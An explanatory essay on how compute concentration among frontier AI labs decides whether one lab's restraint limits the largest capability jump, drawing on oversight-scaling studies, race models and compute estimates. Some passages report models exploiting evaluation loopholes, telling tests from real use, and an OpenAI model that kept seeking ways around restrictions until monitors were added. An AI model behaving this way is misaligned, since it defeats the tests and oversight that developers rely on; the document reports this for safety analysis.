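# How concentration of frontier compute determines whether one AI lab's restraint matters

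## What does it mean for one AI lab to take small steps?

An AI lab takes small steps when it makes each model only slightly more capable than the last. An AI model is a computer program that has learned its abilities from data, and each new model a lab builds can usually do more than the one before. A frontier lab has enough computing capacity, money and know-how to train a model at or near the frontier, which is the highest level of capability that any lab's trained model has reached at a given time, released or not. The reason to take small steps is alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Much of what labs know about alignment comes from studying the models they already have, and those lessons should still apply to the next model if it is only slightly more capable.

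That would be a complete policy for a lab with no rivals, but several labs work at or near the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also train strong models. All of them depend on chip makers such as Nvidia for processors, on hyperscalers to house and run those processors, and on investors to cover what revenue does not. Hyperscalers are the few companies that own the largest data center fleets, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and some labs mainly rent from them. Google and Meta also have frontier labs of their own, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on fast growth in revenue and funding to expand their computing capacity, as Epoch AI points out. A lab's suppliers and investors therefore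 partly determine how large its steps can be and how soon it can take them.

### How a lab makes a model

Developing, training and running AI models all require computing capacity, called compute. Labs measure a training run's size in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

Modern models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the lab trains the network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. Each time a prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) treats this process as the source of a model's intelligence and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing what it produces. Pretraining requires a lot of computation because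 each example takes some operations for every weight in use, and there are billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into something people can use. The lab may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The rewards can come from human ratings, or from automatic checks where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, because the model has to produce many attempts to learn from. Bengio and colleagues rate post-training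 as only moderately compute-intensive, but report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use.

Before a large training run, researchers test new methods at smaller scale, looking for ways to get the same capability from less compute, known as improving algorithmic efficiency. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A lab short of chips therefore has trouble with research as well as with the final run, and it also needs the same chips to serve its customers.

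The size of a step is hard to measure, and there is no agreed way to do it. The FLOP count of a training run is a poor guide because, as Epoch AI notes, training techniques differ in how much capability they yield for a given amount of compute. Pretraining loss, a score for how badly the base model predicts text, is a more direct measure. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as honest and harmless assistants. Two models could therefore have the same loss and differ widely in what they can do. People usually use "small step" to mean a small rise in scores across a broad set of tests.

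### Why the size of a step matters for alignment

A lab about to use a new model relies on tests, safeguards and a record of past failures that it developed with older models. The tests and safeguards are designed for behavior the lab has seen or foreseen. Most of this should still work if the new model is slightly stronger, but a far stronger model may be able to do things that no test looks for, and the people or weaker models who check its work may be unable to follow it.

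Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, base their safety plan partly on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not leap so long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. If this holds, a lab can test its methods as it goes, find the assumptions that break as capability rises, and prepare for the next few increases in scale instead of for a system of unlimited ability. They think a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely run into some major unforeseen problem. They consider smaller surprises tolerable if these are rare and confined to one skill, because the model's weaker skills will then limit the harm it can do.

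Approximate continuity is the claim that gradual increases in inputs produce gradual increases in capabilities. It does not rule out a sudden jump in capabilities when a lab multiplies its training compute fiftyfold between one model and the next. Whoever holds the chips decides whether the inputs increase gradually.

The two claims here are not equally well supported. There is a good deal of evidence that capability rises fairly smoothly with inputs. Shah and colleagues cite a search through the history of technology that found large discontinuities to be rare, and studies in which broad test scores rose predictably with compute. Sudden gains do occur on narrow tasks, but performance almost never goes from chance to above 90 percent in one increase of scale.

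There is less evidence that safety lessons carry over when the step is small. Some of it comes from experiments on oversight, in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) used four games to estimate how often this works, measuring the gap between the systems in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to score about ten points out of eleven. The study looked at a chain of oversight, where each model that passes inspection becomes the overseer of the next, stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debating game, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a party game of hidden roles), 10.0 percent in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4 percent in a war game. The rates fell further with stronger systems.

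The study supports the claim that wide gaps are dangerous, but it is less reassuring about chains of small steps, which failed more often than not in three of the four games. Smaller steps also require more handovers from one overseer to the next, and each handover is another chance to fail, so the study calculates the best number of levels. Games are a loose stand-in for supervising a real frontier model, so the direction of the results matters more than the percentages.

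*Safety Cases* (2024), a study of how a developer might justify claiming that an advanced system is safe, reaches a similar view by argument. Suppose a developer speeds up a safe system twofold, then fivefold, and so on to a hundredfold, and checks at every stage that the system is not faking its good behavior. The developer can then be more confident in the hundredfold version than if it had made a single jump. According to the same passage, however, such amplification probably preserves safety only up to a certain point, which the passage does not specify.

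Experience inside the labs provides evidence both for and against small steps. OpenAI's official method for making the next system safe is to learn from the current one, yet its *How we think about safety and alignment* calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole course of work instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. The old tests had not carried over mainly because the new model was more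 persistent, a change in kind that might barely affect a general capability score. Still, the small step worked as intended, since the failures came to light in limited use and OpenAI could learn from them.

Bengio and colleagues report that models exploit loopholes in evaluations and now more often distinguish a test from real use. Both behaviors can make test results unreliable, which limits what a lab can learn from even a careful comparison of a new model with the old one, whatever the size of the step between them.

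Few people expect much of what is learned about aligning one model to carry over to a far more capable one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a slower pace today, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he likens work on the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. So the premise that small steps help alignment is reasonable and probably right in direction, but nobody seems to have measured how large a step can be before the lessons of the last model stop applying.

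### Smaller steps, slower steps and later release

A lab can show restraint, or do less than it could, in at least three ways. It can limit how much more capable its next model is, limit how soon it builds that model, or finish the model on schedule and release it later. Public debate tends to treat all three as slowing down, but a lab can do any one of them without the others.

A lab that takes small steps may take them very fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that since early 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. A yearly rate alone cannot show whether the steps have grown or become more frequent. If they only became more frequent, each model would be as close to its predecessor as before, but the lab would have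 about a seventh of the time to study it. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that approximate continuity implies nothing about calendar time. Capabilities could rise smoothly with research effort and still leave very little time to notice a problem and react, particularly once AI systems do much of the research.

The opposite case is a lab that waits and then jumps. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models without stopping it, often by controlling the timetable or the inputs. For example, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, and in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* they try to define which activities should count. Such a limit slows progress while it lasts, but the potential for faster progress may build up in the meantime. Larsen, Lifland and Westover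 (2026) call this build-up an overhang, and in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* they find one in nearly every proposal for slowing AI down. If a lab caps its training runs but continues its research, it collects better methods that it has not yet used. If it moves chips from capability research to other work, it can move them back. In either case, progress could surge when the restraint ends, possibly most of the way back to the old trend.

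Larsen and colleagues still favor a cap, because an overhang does net harm only if the later speed-up outweighs the time gained, and because a lab could lift its limits gradually. But a lab that has gone slowly still has to choose small steps when it lifts those limits.

Later release is the weakest of the three as a limit on capability, since the model already exists and the lab can use it internally, including to build the next one. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2 out of concern about malicious uses. A delay keeps the model from people who would misuse it. It also makes it harder for rivals to catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. But delay also has a drawback for safety, because outside users often discover abilities that the developer missed.

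### One lab's step and the industry's step

Suppose two labs' models could be scored on a single scale of capability, although no such scale exists for real labs. Lab A's best model scores 100 and Lab B's scores 96, so the frontier is at 100. Lab A then trains a model that scores 103. Lab A's own step, the rise from its previous model to its new one, is 3 points. The industry step, the rise in the frontier, is also 3 points, because Lab A's previous model was the best in the industry. If Lab B would need four months to reach 103, Lab A has a four-month lead.

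Lab B then uses those months, and a great deal of compute, to build a model that reaches 115. Its own step is 19 points and the industry step is 12. If Lab B had stopped at 102, its own step would have been 6 points and there would have been no industry step, because the frontier would have stayed at Lab A's level.

Lab A has kept to its policy throughout. It took a small step and studied the result, but its findings concern a model 12 points below the one that now exists. Its restraint limited its own step but not Lab B's, so the world can face a large step even when one lab takes only small ones.

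## When does one lab's restraint limit the largest step anyone takes?

One lab's restraint limits the largest step anyone takes if that lab would otherwise have taken it, or if its restraint changes what other labs do. A simple model in which labs ignore one another shows when the first of these conditions holds. Real labs react to each other, so the model is an illustrative starting point, not a forecast.

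If every lab has a score on a single scale of capability, the frontier is the highest score. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) define it the same way in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in their game between two competing AI firms. A lab that holds back lowers the frontier only if it would otherwise have the highest score, and then no further than the second-highest score.

A lab's control over the frontier therefore depends on how close its rivals are. A lab with no rivals has complete control, because its own step always equals the industry step. A leader well ahead of everyone else controls the frontier until another lab catches up. If several labs are level, none controls it, because whichever moves next sets it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper about control over the pace of AI, argues that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world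 safer. This argument is right when labs are level, but too pessimistic when the lab that pauses is well ahead.

### How long a pause delays the frontier

Suppose the leading lab is ahead of the next lab by a time L and pauses for a time D. The leader then reaches the next level of capability up to D later than it would have, while the second lab still reaches it L after the leader's original date. The frontier reaches that level as soon as either lab does, so the pause delays it by at most the smaller of D and L, and by less if the leader makes up some of the lost time afterwards. This assumes that rivals neither speed up in response nor depend on the leader for their own progress.

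If the leader has a two-week lead and pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by only two weeks. The next lab then passes it, and the remaining four weeks of the pause put the leader behind without delaying the frontier further. With a two-month lead, the same pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks and leaves the leader two or three weeks ahead. A second six-week pause would add less than three weeks of delay, because the original two-month lead limits the total delay from all the leader's pauses. A pause of any length delays nothing if the lab is behind or tied with others for the lead.

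D has to be the delay in the leader's capability, which can be much shorter than the pause itself. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks but continued other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used modeling to estimate that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, pausing one stage of development is very different from pausing the whole lab, and a leader with a one-week lead would still be ahead after a delay that short.

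### How a pause changes the size of the step

A pause can delay the frontier and still make the next industry step larger. Suppose the leader is at 100 and a rival at 92 is preparing a jump of 20 points, to 112. If the leader continues in steps of 3 and reaches 106 by the time the rival finishes, the industry step will be 6. If the leader pauses at 100, the industry step will be 12, because the leader will not have covered the first 6 points in smaller steps.

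The rival's own step is 20 points whether or not the leader pauses, because its staff have studied a model at 92 and must now handle one at 112. If the leader kept moving, it has studied a model only 6 points below the rival's new one. This helps the rival only if the leader shares what it learned and those lessons also hold for a model built with different data and training methods. Otherwise, the smaller industry step has little practical value. A leader that paused has had longer to study its model at 100, and may understand that model better than it would have understood any of the later ones.

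Carrying on also has a drawback that the arithmetic leaves out, because a leader that keeps taking small steps may give its rivals methods to copy and a reason to hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that a leading company can pull others toward safer practices more strongly, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that labs take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices in a short, stylized race to a player's position, the opponent's behavior and what happened in the first round. Those findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, so they are suggestive at best. If they hold for real labs, the rival at 92 is more likely to attempt its 20-point jump when the leader is pulling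 away.

### The chance that some lab makes a large jump

The largest own step in the industry is also a maximum over labs, so a lab that rules out large jumps removes only its own chance of making one. Suppose each of N labs independently makes a large jump in a given period with probability 0.2. The chance that none of them does is 0.8^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^N.

| Number of labs | Chance of at least one large jump | Chance if one lab rules it out | Reduction, in percentage points |
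|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 2 | 36% | 20% | 16 |
| 3 | 49% | 36% | 13 |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 8 |
| 10 | 89% | 87% | 3 |

The last column is the restrained lab's own probability of jumping, 20 percent, multiplied by the probability that no other lab jumps. One lab's restraint matters only in periods when it would have been the only lab to jump, and these become rarer as the number of labs grows. Its restraint removes nearly half of the risk when there are two labs, but only about an eighth when there are five.

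The 0.2 is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Labs buy similar chips and read the same research, so a promising new method could tempt them all at once. In the extreme case, either every lab jumps or none does, so the chance of a large jump is 20 percent however many labs there are, and one lab's restraint doesn't reduce it unless that lab is the only one. The calculation also overstates the benefit of restraint if a rival gets the chips a cautious lab gives up and becomes more likely to jump. Some labs are also less able to jump than others, so N should count only those with enough chips and money.

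### Followers who learn from the leader

The delay limit assumes that rivals would progress just as fast if the leader stopped. But followers learn from a leader's published methods and products, and sometimes train on its models' outputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances both through its own research and through what spreads from the leader. The amount that spreads each month is a fixed fraction of the gap between them, so it shrinks as the follower catches up.

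Suppose a follower is at 92 and the leader is at 100, and both gain 1.33 points a month, which puts the follower six months behind. The follower's own research supplies 0.27 points a month, and it borrows the other 1.06 from the leader. If the leader stops at 100, the follower has less left to borrow as the gap closes, so its speed falls toward 0.27 points a month. It takes 12 months to catch up, instead of the six it would take at its original speed. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of borrowed progress to own progress when the leader stops (about 3.9 here) and δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by borrowing (about 0.13).

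The L in the delay limit should therefore be the time a rival would need to catch up after the leader stops, which can be well above the number of months the rival is behind today. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. In this example, it keeps its lead indefinitely if it gains at least 0.27 points a month, a fifth of its old speed. But the gap keeps narrowing, so the later the leader stops completely, the shorter the pause it could take without losing its lead.

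Gan took the six months and the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and worked out from them that borrowing must supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured that share. The model also concerns two countries, with a follower whose own research is weak. When Gan kept the follower six months behind but gave it as much compute as the leader, it caught up in 4.4 months, because compute had grown since the leader made the same progress. Two American labs with similar numbers of chips probably resemble this case more than the original one, and the extra room may not exist for them.

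As compute grows, a follower can close the same capability gap in less time. If both countries pause and the follower later resumes in secret, it needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. A leader relying on its lead to cover a pause should therefore estimate how fast rivals could move now, because an estimate based on their past speed will overstate the lead.

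### Racing to the precipice

Rivals may also change their plans when a lab holds back, and economists and philosophers have studied such reactions with formal models of AI races. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

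A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can improve its position a lot by taking more risks.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds a risk of disaster ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by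 ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with enmity and with the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to calculate what one cautious team would achieve, though they do not do so themselves. Suppose one team commits to total safety, again with μ and e equal to 1. In a two-team race, the other team does best by raising its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it can now win often without taking much risk. The probability of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. In a five-team race, the cautious team almost never wins, and the other four still compete with each other. They raise their safety only from 0.2 to about 0.25, and the probability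 of disaster falls from 80 percent to about 75 percent. The table of large jumps shows the same pattern, but here it results from teams responding to each other.

With the same values and two teams, the probability of disaster rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. The probability is also 67 percent if every team knows everyone's capability. In that case the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so two equally capable teams take no precautions.

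More teams usually mean more danger in this model, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams the more useful measure in most situations.

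The model's largest simplification is that the race happens only once. Every team makes a single choice, one team wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real frontier labs train one system after another and adjust to what their rivals release. A lab that loses one round can compete in the next, and it can train a dangerous system without being in first place. In the model, precautions also always slow a team down, but a real lab may learn things from careful work that make its next system better.

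### How rivals respond when one lab slows down

In later models, firms divide resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it took part. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than this, since firms spend some of the extra on safety, but makes things worse when there are more.

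In their model, even one company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three authors work. Making a credible commitment is harder than announcing one, because rivals have to believe that the company will keep to its slower pace when it could gain by speeding up.

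*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model, of how far rivals would slow. Three equal labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year earlier than a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning relative to that rival by 2.5. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds to the industry but keeps all the benefit of arriving early.

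A lab in this position delays another month only if that removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Labs bound by a common rule would delay another month for a cut of 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets the loss from receiving their profits later. A lab in a three-lab race needs a cut of 8.3 points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prize, which a lab risks losing only if it delays alone. The required cut is 5.0 points with two labs in the race and 10.6 with four.

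Without restraint, the three labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and face a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule holding all three to the pace that serves their joint interest would lower that probability to about 6 percent. When one lab alone adopts this pace, the other two cut their research share only to 35 percent, and the probability falls to 57 percent. The one lab thus achieves 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. With a milder cut, to 10 percent research, it would achieve 30 percent of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

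In this model, one lab's restraint can make its rivals either slow down or speed up. When one lab holds back a little, each rival has a better chance at the prize. Each rival then expects a better future, so it is less willing to take risks to improve its odds further. But if there are more than two labs, each rival also moves closer to even odds, where an extra month of speed improves its chances most. Gan shows that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the rest of each lab's stake, where N is the number of labs. This threshold is 0 for two labs, so the rival always slows down, but it is 3 for three labs and 15 for five. With many labs, a small act of restraint could therefore make rivals go faster unless the prize is much larger than everything else they stand to lose.

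These probabilities come from assumptions. The 75 percent is a scenario figure from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend 50 percent of their compute on research. When Gan started from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead, a racing lab would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 1.7 percentage points. The finding that one lab gets a modest part of the benefit seems more reliable than the exact figure of 27 percent.

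Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, so labs would gain nothing from racing and would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave a lot out, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals. Still, the result suggests that when followers learn very quickly, the leader has less reason to race and less power to set the pace.

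### Can a leader's pause start a joint slowdown?

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international way to slow AI down. They agreed that competitive pressure keeps any one lab from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. If that were exactly right, a unilateral pause could never benefit the lab that made it.

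Fudenberg and Koh find that the game can take a more hopeful form. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from not at all to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a steady rate slower than that maximum. While the frontier is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

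When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer the best response to a rival that always races, and slowing down becomes an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible, because each firm will race or hold to a safe pace depending on which it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both make restraint easier to sustain.

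The effect of a leader's pause in the middle range depends on what the follower does after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the leader starts at the safety threshold, slows to the rate at which safety is improving and lets the follower catch up. If the follower then slows too, both firms stay at a safe pace permanently. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along. Even this loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make a profit-maximizing leader race in this example.

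The follower in this equilibrium races until it catches up, so the leader has to be willing to lose its whole lead. It will accept that loss only if the frontier is not too far above the safety threshold. Otherwise, waiting for safety to catch up would mean forgoing growth and remaining in danger for too long, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Restraint is therefore easier to start early, before models' capabilities get far ahead of what anyone knows about controlling them.

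Hidden models make joint restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. In much of the middle range, joint restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other can react. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer because their race happens only once, so knowing your position can only tempt you to gamble. In a continuing race, a firm that sees what its rival is doing can respond, and expecting that response deters the rival from cheating. Doubt about the technology itself may still help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and finds more room for a mutual pause when neither is sure that superintelligence is possible, and when the winner's advantage is smaller.

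### What the race models leave out

These models can show when labs would slow down, but not when they would choose smaller steps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms cannot jump, because capability rises continuously and no faster than a fixed limit. Gan's model includes a danger from training stronger AI models, but that danger depends on the total capability gained. At a given level of safety knowledge, one step of 20 points therefore adds as much danger as twenty steps of 1 point.

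These papers also leave out the main reason for taking small steps, which is to learn from each AI model before building the next. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. In Gan's calibration, safety knowledge grows with time and safety research, and a month of research adds as much after a small step as after a huge one. If the papers' models included learning from each step, a careful leader could be more valuable, provided it shared what it learned, and a reckless rival could be more dangerous.

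The assumption that matters most for real labs is probably that competitors are equal. Gan gives each lab the same growing stock of compute, and Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed, so every competitor could race if it wanted to. Real labs have very different numbers of chips. A lab with too few chips cannot make a large jump, however much it would gain from one, so a leader should not count it as a rival when deciding whether holding back is worthwhile.

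## How many labs can train at the frontier, and what does it cost to join them?

At the end of 2025, about five labs had enough compute to sustain a research program at the frontier. Many more organizations could have paid for one very large training run, but only two or three labs were close to the lead. A cautious leading lab has to watch all of these groups, because the labs just behind it limit how long it can usefully pause, and any lab with enough chips might attempt a large jump.

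### Compute at the five largest labs

The best public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers the compute that labs use for research, training and serving customers. The figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025, median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five labs' total |
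|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of DeepMind, but the two intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain.

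Epoch AI used a different method for each lab. For OpenAI, it started with the 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. It assumed that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation, and calculated how many chips that much power could run. As a check, it also estimated the total from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, which gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result.

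The Anthropic figure is based on a less neutral source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI did on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year. An Amazon campus built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips, so a total above a million is plausible.

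The main difficulty in estimating compute for DeepMind and Meta's lab is deciding how much of the parent company's fleet to count. Google owned about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that 69 percent of that fleet was running and that DeepMind used 46 percent of the running chips, though DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent. Meta's lab shared a running fleet of about 1.7 million H100e with the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI gives it roughly half. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceXAI has published chip counts for its two large data centers near Memphis.

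### The effective number of labs

The effective number of labs is the number of equal-sized labs that would give the same concentration of compute as the real, unequal ones. It equals one divided by the sum of the labs' squared shares of total compute. The median estimates give 4.5, so compute is only a little more concentrated among these labs than it would be among five equal ones.

Although the intervals are wide, the effective number only ranges from 3.6, for the most unequal combination of values within them, to 4.9, for the most equal. All five estimates would have to be wrong in a particular way to produce either extreme. If only the DeepMind estimate is wrong, and its true compute is at the top of its interval, the effective number falls to 4.1.

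The result depends more on which labs are included. Adding ten labs with 100,000 H100e each would raise the effective number from 4.5 to 6.0, although none of the ten would have a fifth of SpaceXAI's compute. The calculation also doesn't separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so the two labs were closer in research capacity than in total compute.

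Concentration hardly changed during 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 give an effective number of 4.6 labs. Over the following year, the five labs' combined compute grew from about 1.5 million to 6.1 million H100e, so a small lab had to roughly triple its compute to avoid falling far behind.

Epoch AI has not yet published a full set of estimates for 2026, but there are signs that compute is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e by the middle of the year, after its parent company had rented some of its chips to Anthropic. The effective number would fall to about 4.1 if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their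 compute during 2026, DeepMind and Meta tripled theirs, and SpaceXAI doubled its own. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain share, but five labs would still have over a million H100e each.

### One large run or a research program

A lab needs far less compute for one large training run than for a research program. Epoch AI converts other chips into H100e by comparing their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, where an H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second. Labs often train in more precise 16-bit arithmetic, which runs about half as fast. Chips also sit idle while data reaches them, so this estimate assumes they reach 40 percent of their maximum speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 H100e can then do about 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. In 8-bit arithmetic, the run would take about 15 days.

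At $2 per H100e-hour, a typical price in recent years, 29 days on these chips would cost about $140 million. Cloud companies usually want contracts of several years for this much capacity, which would cost $1.75 billion a year. Many technology companies and governments could still afford that. The world had about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five largest labs used about 6 million of them. The rest was enough for nearly a hundred fleets of 100,000, although much of it was already in use for other work.

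A research program is much more expensive because the final run is only a small part of it. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research and development at the end of 2025, nine times the fleet in this example. In 2024, the latest year for which Epoch AI has a breakdown, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Other labs show a similar pattern. A company with 100,000 H100e could train one large model using methods others had already tested, but it could test few of its own.

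Even that one model might not reach the frontier. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, less than a seventh as much. Yet GPT-5 came out only a month later and scored three points higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024.

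Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a US rule from early 2025 used 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. When they wrote, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expected 165 models above the lower threshold (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (90 percent interval 45 to 148).

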